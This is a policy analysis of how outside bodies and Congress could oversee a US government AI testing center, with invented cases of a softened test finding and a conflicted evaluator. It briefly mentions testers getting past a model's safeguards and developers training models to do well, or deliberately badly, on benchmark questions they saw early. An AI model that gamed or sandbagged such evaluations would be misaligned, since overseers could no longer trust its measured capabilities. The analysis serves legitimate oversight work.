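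GAO's next leader would have to decide how hard to press. In November Government Executive reported that Trump had nominated Eric Ueland, deputy director of the White House budget office, to a 15-year term as head of GAO. Ueland said he was not "a plant" and promised to oversee the administration he had helped run. If the Senate confirms him, a dispute over the center could set him against his former boss, budget director Russ Vought, who is one of two people who can block a GAO lawsuit.

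The press revealed this change too. The inspector general or GAO could report on how it affected the center's work, and the visiting committee could tell Congress that it no longer knew who was in charge. None of the three could reverse the change, because the President has wide freedom to decide who supervises a program that no statute assigns to a particular office.

### Case 3, an illustration: a softened finding

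In this invented case, the center has resumed publishing and is testing a model from Alder, the hypothetical developer. Testers with ordinary programming skills get past the model's safeguards in 18 of 20 attempts. They write in their draft that the safeguards "fail against a moderately skilled attacker".

An Alder executive phones a manager at the center, calls the sentence unfair, and says Alder is reconsidering whether to share its next model before release. The manager removes the figure and changes the sentence to "could be strengthened further". The center publishes the new version.

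Perhaps ten people know what happened. The visiting committee would almost certainly not hear of it unless one of those people told a member. The inspector general might hear of it through its hotline. If nobody complained, an auditor would have to come across the right file to find out.

The odds depend on the sample. Suppose the center has 40 completed evaluations and auditors choose ten at random. If the center softened only one finding, they have a 25 percent chance of picking that test. If it softened three, the chance of picking at least one is about 59 percent:

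1 − (30 × 29 × 28) / (40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 0.59

The auditors would do better to start with the public summaries of the tests in which models performed worst. If the summary of a bad result were mild, they would have good reason to open the file.

They would then have to work out whether Alder had corrected a mistake or used its leverage. Alder might have pointed out that the center tested a version without the filter that every customer would get. In that case, the center should have repeated the 20 attempts with the filter on. If the attack then worked only twice, the milder sentence would be fair, though the report should still have explained the first result.

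If the center never repeated the attempts, the timing of the change would look bad but would not prove why the manager made it. The inspector general could interview the manager and subpoena Alder's notes of the call. GAO could interview the manager only if the manager agreed, and it could not demand Alder's notes unless it already had a right to them. GAO might also have trouble getting the draft, because the administration could try to protect it as an internal deliberation.

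GAO could also try the attack on Alder's released model, as it did with other companies' products. If the attack usually worked, the published summary would be hard to defend. A failed attack would tell GAO less, because Alder might have fixed the problem since the test.

Auditors could judge the manager against President Trump's May 2025 order on "gold standard science", which tells agencies that their science should be transparent, open about error and uncertainty, and free of conflicts of interest. The center could hardly claim to have met that standard if it removed the 18-out-of-20 figure without a technical reason.

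Either auditor could publish its findings and recommend that the center correct the summary, but NIST could refuse. The officials who run the center could correct the report themselves, but would already have done so if they had thought the change was wrong.

### Case 4, an illustration: a job offer during a test

This case is also invented. Ellis, an evaluator at the center, grades the hacking tests of Alder's model.

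- 2 March: the center assigns Ellis to the test.
- 9 March: a recruiter from Alder writes to Ellis, who replies that they should talk when the test is over.
- 23 March: they discuss salary anyway.
- 10 April: Ellis signs the final grades, which give the model 61 successes in 200 tasks.
- 1 July: Ellis starts work at Alder.

Ellis should have left the test on 9 March, because the first reply was a postponement, which federal ethics rules don't count as a refusal. By 23 March, the criminal conflict-of-interest statute probably applied to Ellis because of the negotiation.

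The center might know nothing until Ellis resigned. Senior officials who file public financial disclosures must tell their ethics office within three business days of starting to negotiate for a private job, but an evaluator on an ordinary federal salary usually doesn't have to. The most likely source of a complaint is a colleague who sees Ellis's new job announced online and remembers the dates.

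The visiting committee could only ask here whether the center has a policy on job talks. GAO could examine that policy and check how often staff had recused themselves from tests, but it would normally refer an allegation about one person to the inspector general.

The inspector general is the right body for this case. Investigators could compare Ellis's emails and grading records with messages subpoenaed from Alder. If the Justice Department then prosecuted, the maximum sentence would be one year in prison, or five years if the violation was willful.

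The public might learn very little. An inspector general often describes a closed investigation in a few sentences, without names, and may publish nothing if it finds no wrongdoing. Ellis would have left the government by then, so NIST could no longer discipline or dismiss Ellis.

A prosecution would not settle whether the grades were right. Suppose Ellis had marked 15 doubtful attempts as failures when another evaluator would have counted them as successes. The model's score should then have been 76 successes, or 38 percent instead of 30.5 percent. To find out, someone would have to grade the saved records again. The inspector general could recommend this, but only the center's managers could order it.

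The result could have been different if the center had moved to the White House before the test. Ellis would no longer have worked for Commerce, so the department's inspector general would have had little authority over the case. The Justice Department could still have investigated a crime, but it would have had less reason to check whether the center's other tests had the same problem.

### The three checks and the five points of contact

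The four cases barely cover two of the five places where a developer could influence the center: the terms of the developer's agreement with the center and the resources that companies supply.

The terms are the easier of the two to examine. An auditor could compare the 2024 agreements with the renegotiated versions, then read the correspondence to see who proposed each change. A new right for a developer to delay publication would deserve more attention than a change in the center's name.

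Resources are harder to assess. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (October 2026) reported on DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI made to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Scale is helping the government measure risks in products made by Scale's own customers. That does not make the benchmark biased, and few organizations have the skills to build one. An auditor would want to know who chose the questions and whether any developer saw them early, because a company could train its model to do well, or deliberately badly, on questions it had already seen.

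In the table, "legal reach" means what each body may ask for or obtain while the center remains part of NIST. "Actual use" means what each is publicly known to have done by early December 2026. The inspector general or GAO may have begun work without announcing it.

| Point of contact | | Visiting committee | Inspector general | GAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement terms | Legal reach | May ask; NIST may refuse | The agreements and NIST's files on the negotiations; a developer's files by subpoena, if an audit needs them | The agreements and NIST's files; generally not a developer's |
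| | Actual use | Saw a slide on partnerships in March 2026 | None published | None published |
| Conduct of tests | Legal reach | May ask; NIST may refuse | The center's test records; a developer's logs of those tests by subpoena | Test records at the center and other agencies, except some intelligence records |
| | Actual use | Saw a slide on the tests in March 2026 | None published | Tested four companies' released products itself, but did not review the center's tests |
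| Wording and release of findings | Legal reach | May ask; NIST may refuse | All saved drafts and comments | The same, though the President or budget director may be able to block a lawsuit over drafts |
| | Actual use | Heard that developers receive results in confidence; the minutes record no question about it | None published | None published |
| Staff interests and job moves | Legal reach | May ask about policy, but has no right to personal files | Disclosure forms and emails; a developer's hiring records by subpoena | The center's ethics records and procedures; generally not a developer's hiring records |
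| | Actual use | NIST asked for advice on recruitment; the minutes record no question about conflicts of interest | None published | None published |
| Resources from developers and their suppliers | Legal reach | May ask; NIST may refuse | NIST's records of what it received; a company's records by subpoena, if an audit needs them | NIST's records; a company's only where a law or agreement already gives access |
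| | Actual use | Discussed the NIST AI Consortium in March 2026 | None published | None published |

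## Congress as recipient of the findings, and the bills that would change the checks

All three bodies send their findings to Congress, and none can order the center to act. If NIST rejected a recommendation about the center, the outcome would depend on which lawmakers took an interest and what powers they had.

### What committees control

Congress can change the center's budget, question its managers in public, demand its records and rewrite its legal duties. It does this mostly through committees. The House Science Committee oversees NIST, and House Rule X requires it to review nonmilitary research programs continuously. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee oversees NIST.

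The two committees can authorize money for the center, which means approving an amount that Congress may later spend, but the appropriations committees set the actual figure and can attach conditions to it. For instance, they could hold back $2 million of the center's $10 million until NIST told them how many finished test reports it had withheld. None of the three outside bodies can withhold money this way.

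A committee's chair comes from the majority party and largely decides which hearings the committee holds and which bills it considers. House rules let a committee issue subpoenas and delegate that power to its chair. Minority members have to work around the chair's control. At a Science Committee meeting in June 2026, Representative Luz Rivas, a Democrat, did not offer an amendment to a bill on data centers and complained that the majority had threatened to pull the bill if she even offered one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

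That August, Representatives Zoe Lofgren and George Whitesides, also Democrats on the committee, wrote to Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, about a research program. House Science Committee Democrats' *Letter to Dir. Kratsios on OSTP Initiative* (2026) asks for a briefing because, as members of the minority, they "lack the ability to compel" testimony.

A minority member can also ask officials outside Congress to act. Lofgren asked the Commerce Department's inspector general to look into Nvidia. She and her colleagues also asked the Justice Department to consider prosecuting the Energy Secretary over his testimony to the committee, according to E&E News' *Democrats refer Wright to DOJ over grant comments*. That request was unlikely to succeed because it went to an acting Attorney General in the same administration.

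GAO is a better route because it gives a ranking member's request the same priority as a chair's. Neither party appears to have asked GAO to review the center. In February 2026, Representatives Brian Babin and Jay Obernolte, who chair the Science Committee and its research subcommittee, asked GAO to review state and federal AI regulations (PYMNTS, *Lawmakers Seek GAO Review of State and Federal AI Regulations*, 2026). They could have used the same letter to ask about the center's dealings with developers.

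### Letters about the center in 2026

Lawmakers from both parties wrote to the administration after the center stopped publishing its test reports in June.

- On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, released his letter asking the White House to let the center publish again. Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) presents this as a way to keep America's competitive edge.
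- On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked for the administration's policy on limiting access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). They addressed the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) to six officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.
- On 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China's Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick about the center itself. Khanna (2026), in *Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI*, asked about its lack of a permanent leader and its unpublished findings.

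Khanna's question about findings was narrower than Budd's. He asked why the center had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, and cited reporting that linked the change to the gap in leadership, according to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026). The question was reasonable for a member of that committee, but a full answer would have given Congress no information about whether an American developer had influenced a test.

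No official appears to have published a reply to any of these letters. The administration had little reason to hurry, since Budd wrote as a single senator and the other writers belonged to the minority party.

### Two years without a formal reply

On 16 October 2026, Lofgren wrote to Lutnick that his department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years and had not produced "a single responsive document, communication, or record". She gave him until 5:00 p.m. on 6 November, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). The Energy Secretary received a similar letter with the same deadline.

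Her complaint covers all her requests to Commerce, at least one of which had nothing to do with AI testing. Defense Daily's *Science Committee Dem Wants Commerce Department To Explain USA Rare Earth Investment* describes her questions about a planned $1.6 billion federal investment in a minerals company for which Lutnick's former firm was helping to raise private money. The letter is therefore evidence of how Commerce treats a ranking member in general, but it does not show that the department is especially protective of the center.

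Neither Lofgren nor the department appears to have announced a reply by the deadline or in the month after it.

On 12 November Lofgren sent notices to more than 30 companies, individuals and agencies, telling them to preserve their records. The private recipients had ties to investigations by the House Science Committee's Democrats. The committee oversees the agencies that received notices, so Commerce or NIST was probably among them. House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight* (2026) quotes a warning to the private recipients that destroying material could count as obstruction of Congress.

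The legal force of that warning is uncertain because the criminal statute on obstructing Congress protects inquiries by either house or by a committee, and Lofgren did not speak for her committee's majority in November. Agencies, however, are already required by the Federal Records Act to keep records of their decisions. Lofgren reminded them that this duty covers government business on personal devices and in encrypted messaging apps.

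For the center, this duty matters most for drafts. Under the National Archives' regulations, a draft generally counts as a federal record if staff circulated it for comment and it contains substantive notes that help explain a decision. A draft test report with a developer's comments in the margin would usually qualify. Web pages are easier to lose than drafts. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

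### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won control of the House in November 2026. Lofgren, who has led the Science Committee's Democrats since 2023, is likely to chair the committee in the Congress that begins on 3 January. According to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026), she wants laws that are "more prescriptive on how money is spent", to stop agencies from withholding funds that Congress told them to use.

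The change matters more for her power to obtain records than for her access to GAO, because she could already ask GAO for a review. Suppose she asked for the center's draft report on a model from Alder, the hypothetical developer, and NIST refused.

1. In January the committee would adopt its rules, including any that let the chair issue subpoenas alone.
2. She would write to NIST with a deadline. The letter would carry more weight than her earlier ones because a subpoena could follow it.
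3. If NIST missed the deadline, she could subpoena the draft and call Arvind Raman, who runs both NIST and the center, to explain the refusal at a public hearing.
4. If the administration still refused, the committee and then the full House could vote to hold an official in contempt. The House could sue, or refer the case to the Justice Department, which has usually declined to prosecute officials who withheld records on a President's instructions.

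The last step could take years. Subpoenaing Alder would be quicker, because the company has its own copy of its comments and perhaps of the draft, and a private company cannot claim executive privilege. GAO generally cannot demand those papers from Alder, so a committee chair is its most useful ally in any review of developers' influence.

Lofgren may not spend her time on the center. The priorities she gave FedScoop include canceled energy grants, withheld science funds and the closure of an environmental research office, and the center is tiny compared with these. AI is one of her three priorities for legislation, although she expects politics to make it harder to legislate on than quantum technology or fusion. Her district includes part of Silicon Valley, so she will know some people in the AI industry better than most chairs would.

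### Two bills to put the center into law

Two bills would give the center the founding statute it lacks. Obernolte introduced one of them, H.R. 9363, in the House on 18 June 2026, with five Republican and two Democratic cosponsors, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The Science Committee advanced it unanimously a week later. The full House does not appear to have voted on it.

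Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell introduced S. 3952 with two colleagues on 26 February 2026. The bill remains in committee, and its latest recorded action is an order for a corrected printing, according to Modern Action. The Senate Commerce Committee approved an earlier version in 2024, but supporters failed to attach it to that year's defense bill, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026).

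Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first. Their sponsors could then reintroduce them, and the oversight clauses could change.

The table compares the text that Obernolte's committee posted, a draft dated 16 June, with the Senate bill as introduced.

| | House bill (H.R. 9363) | Senate bill (S. 3952) |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of test findings | The center's director may publish them | No duty to publish them |
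| Reports to Congress | Yearly, on the center's budget, goals, consultations, staffing gaps and foreign competition | Yearly, on what members of a new consortium contributed |
| GAO | Nothing | A report on laws that hinder AI and studies of prize competitions, but no review of the center |
| Inspector general | Nothing | A yearly audit of outside workers and who pays them |
| Advisory bodies | No new body, but the center must consult developers before it publishes guidelines | A consortium that includes developers, which the NIST director must consult at least quarterly |
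| Conflicts of interest | Nothing | Outside workers must certify that they will not do work reserved for government |
| Developers' information | Secret unless the developer consents, and governments may not use it to regulate the developer | The company decides what is confidential, and only it and the center may see that material |

### What the House bill would change

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year for it. The statute would expire after five years.

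The bill's most useful clause for oversight places the center "in the National Institute of Standards and Technology". The President could probably now move the center to the White House without asking Congress. Under the bill, moving the whole center would require a new law, so the visiting committee and the inspector general would keep their authority over it. The Commerce Secretary could study a transfer, but only one that moved the center to another part of the department or made it an agency of its own. The clause would not stop the White House from borrowing the center's officials or directing them informally.

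The bill would also give auditors a legal standard, because it lists duties they could check the center against. These include evaluating advanced American models as well as models from adversary countries. The duty to evaluate American models would be especially helpful, because a center that tested only Chinese models would violate it.

The bill would not end the halt in publication, because it leaves each decision to the director. The director could cite the statute as authority to publish. But the Secretary appoints the director, and the bill does not protect a director who publishes against the White House's wishes.

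The yearly report would go to the House Science and Senate Commerce committees. It would have to cover the center's consultations, including its discussions with developers before it publishes guidelines. Congress would therefore learn something about the industry's part in writing the center's advice. The Secretary would not have to tell Congress how many tests the center ran, how many reports it withheld, what its agreements allow or what changes a developer requested.

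The confidentiality clause covers "any information" a developer shares with the director for the center's work, whether or not it is a trade secret, and exempts it indefinitely from the Freedom of Information Act. Alder's email asking the center to soften a sentence would be secret unless Alder agreed to release it. The clause would not cover the center's own score of 61 tasks out of 200, as long as publishing it did not reveal something Alder had supplied.

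Auditors should still be able to read Alder's email, because the clause does not mention the inspector general or GAO, but they might have to describe the email without quoting it.

The ban on using a developer's information to regulate that developer could also affect export controls, though its sponsors may not intend this. If the Commerce Department relied on such information to impose controls like those it briefly placed on Anthropic's models in 2026, the developer could argue that the bill made them illegal.

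Obernolte himself called the funding insufficient. Roll Call reported that he proposed $100 million a year and an end to the bill's limit of 15 specially paid technical experts, then withdrew both amendments. Babin also wanted more money but worried about the bill's prospects. Roll Call describes a debate about resources and mentions no amendment on audits or conflicts of interest. More money would still help against capture, because the specialist positions could pay up to the Vice President's salary, which would help the center keep people whom developers want to hire.

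### What the Senate bill would change

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* would also place the center in NIST. It deals less with testing unreleased models and more with standards, shared test facilities and public data.

The bill's audit of outside workers would close a gap. The bill calls these workers "temporary fellows", a term that covers contractors, consultants and anyone else who works for an agency without being a federal employee. Each year the inspector general would count them and report what they did and who paid them. If Alder paid the salary of an engineer on loan to the center, the audit would show it. The findings would go to ranking members as well as chairs, so the minority could see them without anyone's permission.

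The inspector general has to fit mandatory projects into the yearly plan, so the center would no longer always lose out to larger programs. But the audit would not cover test findings. It would also not cover Ellis, the hypothetical evaluator who discussed a job with Alder during a test, because Ellis was a federal employee.

Congress would learn from the yearly report on the consortium about some of the resources that companies supply. The bill does not define "contribution", though, and the report might omit a company that gave the center a private benchmark under a separate agreement. The consortium could not serve as a watchdog, because its job is to support the center and its members would include the developers.

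The Senate bill's weakest point is its secrecy clause, which would let a company mark any material it provided as confidential. Access would then be "limited to the private sector person and the Center". Read literally, that wording would deny access to the rest of NIST, the intelligence agencies that help with tests, and Congress.

The inspector general would have a strong claim to records, because the clause does not name inspectors general and so cannot override their right of access. GAO's position would be less secure. The clause does not name GAO either, so it should not block a GAO lawsuit, but an agency could argue that it does in order to delay.

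One added sentence, stating that nothing in the section limits the access of GAO, the inspector general or congressional committees, would prevent the dispute.

### Gaps that both bills leave

Neither bill requires the center to publish its agreements, give them to Congress, or record what a developer asks it to change. Neither restricts job talks between the center's employees and developers beyond existing law. GAO would still have no right to a developer's test logs.

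Congress could deal with most of this in a few lines of legislation. It could require the center to log every change a developer requests to a draft, with the reason for accepting or refusing it, and order GAO to examine a sample of the logs every two years. GAO would treat such an order as one of its top priorities. Access to developers' own logs would need a separate clause, perhaps one making it a condition of every testing agreement.

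### Audits of the developers themselves

Other proposals would rely less on the center's own tests and have independent auditors examine the developers. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July 2026, would set national rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, with the heaviest duties on the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

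Under that bill, the center would certify "independent verification organizations". Each large developer would have to retain one, give it enough access to company materials and let it report its audits to the center, according to Cybersecurity Dive. An audit report held by the center would be an agency record, so GAO could normally read it and see some evidence from inside a developer that it cannot demand today.

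The developer would still hire its own auditor, and an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. A second group of companies would also want the center's approval.

The FRONTIER Act made little visible progress before the election. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on keeping AI systems contained. In mid-September, ten representatives from both parties urged House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately, but the Speaker canceled the last day of votes and the House left for the campaign, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026).

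Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a different way to choose auditors in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors against minimum standards, assign one to each audit, and oversee their work. Developers that opted in would pay fees to finance the system.

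Assigning auditors is the best part of the plan, because an auditor that Alder did not choose would have less to gain from pleasing it. The proposal compares AI auditing with financial auditing, in which accredited auditors check company accounts under the supervision of an independent board. The clearinghouse would go further than that model, since public companies still select and pay their own auditors.

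Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors partly because of two Supreme Court decisions. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and in *Slaughter* it made it easier for a President to remove the heads of independent agencies. They conclude that federal agencies will find it harder to provide neutral technical oversight themselves and should supervise private experts instead.

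The center's year of dismissals and halted reports supports the argument, but the argument also applies to the clearinghouse. A President who could replace the clearinghouse's head could influence which auditors it accredited and which developers they examined. Participation would also be voluntary, so a developer that disliked its auditor could leave and stop paying fees, much as a developer can now stop sharing models with the center.

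The clearinghouse also would not examine the center's own conduct. If an outside audit of Alder's model were similar enough to the center's test to compare, it might show that the center had been too generous, but only someone with access to the center's drafts could find out why.

### Objections to more oversight

The center is small, and every review takes time from people who could be testing models. Suppose it has 40 staff and an audit takes half the time of two of them for six months. That is half a year of one person's work, or 1.25 percent of the staff's time for the year. The real burden would be greater, because auditors would want time from the managers and lead testers, who are the hardest to replace. If GAO, the inspector general and a committee all asked similar questions in the same year, the center could reasonably complain.

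Auditors spend much of their time reconstructing decisions that nobody wrote down. If testers logged each requested change when it arrived, which would take a few minutes, auditors could read the log and interview fewer people. GAO already checks whether an inspector general is working on a subject before it starts its own work. The bills could also drop less useful duties. The Senate bill would require the center to examine how AI could help fight fraud and to draw up a list of high-priority occupations for training, and either task could take as long as an audit.

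Leaks are a more serious worry, since a congressional committee chair who wants attention might release a document that an auditor would have protected. But Congress doesn't need to read any methods of attack to learn who paid an outside worker, how many reports the center withheld and how often it accepted a developer's changes.

Supporters of the present system could also warn that developers will stop cooperating if they expect their dealings with the center to reach a committee. The House bill's secrecy clause is plainly meant to reassure developers. The risk is probably higher in 2027 than in 2026, since a chair with subpoena power and a long list of unanswered letters is about to take over.

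Auditors can already read the center's files, so a log or a regular GAO review would add little to the scrutiny developers have accepted. A committee could start with NIST's copies and subpoena a company only if those were incomplete. If developers would stop working with the center just because an auditor might see what they had asked it to change, Congress would have good reason to see those requests. The FRONTIER Act would also weaken the threat to leave, because a large developer that left would still have to undergo an audit.
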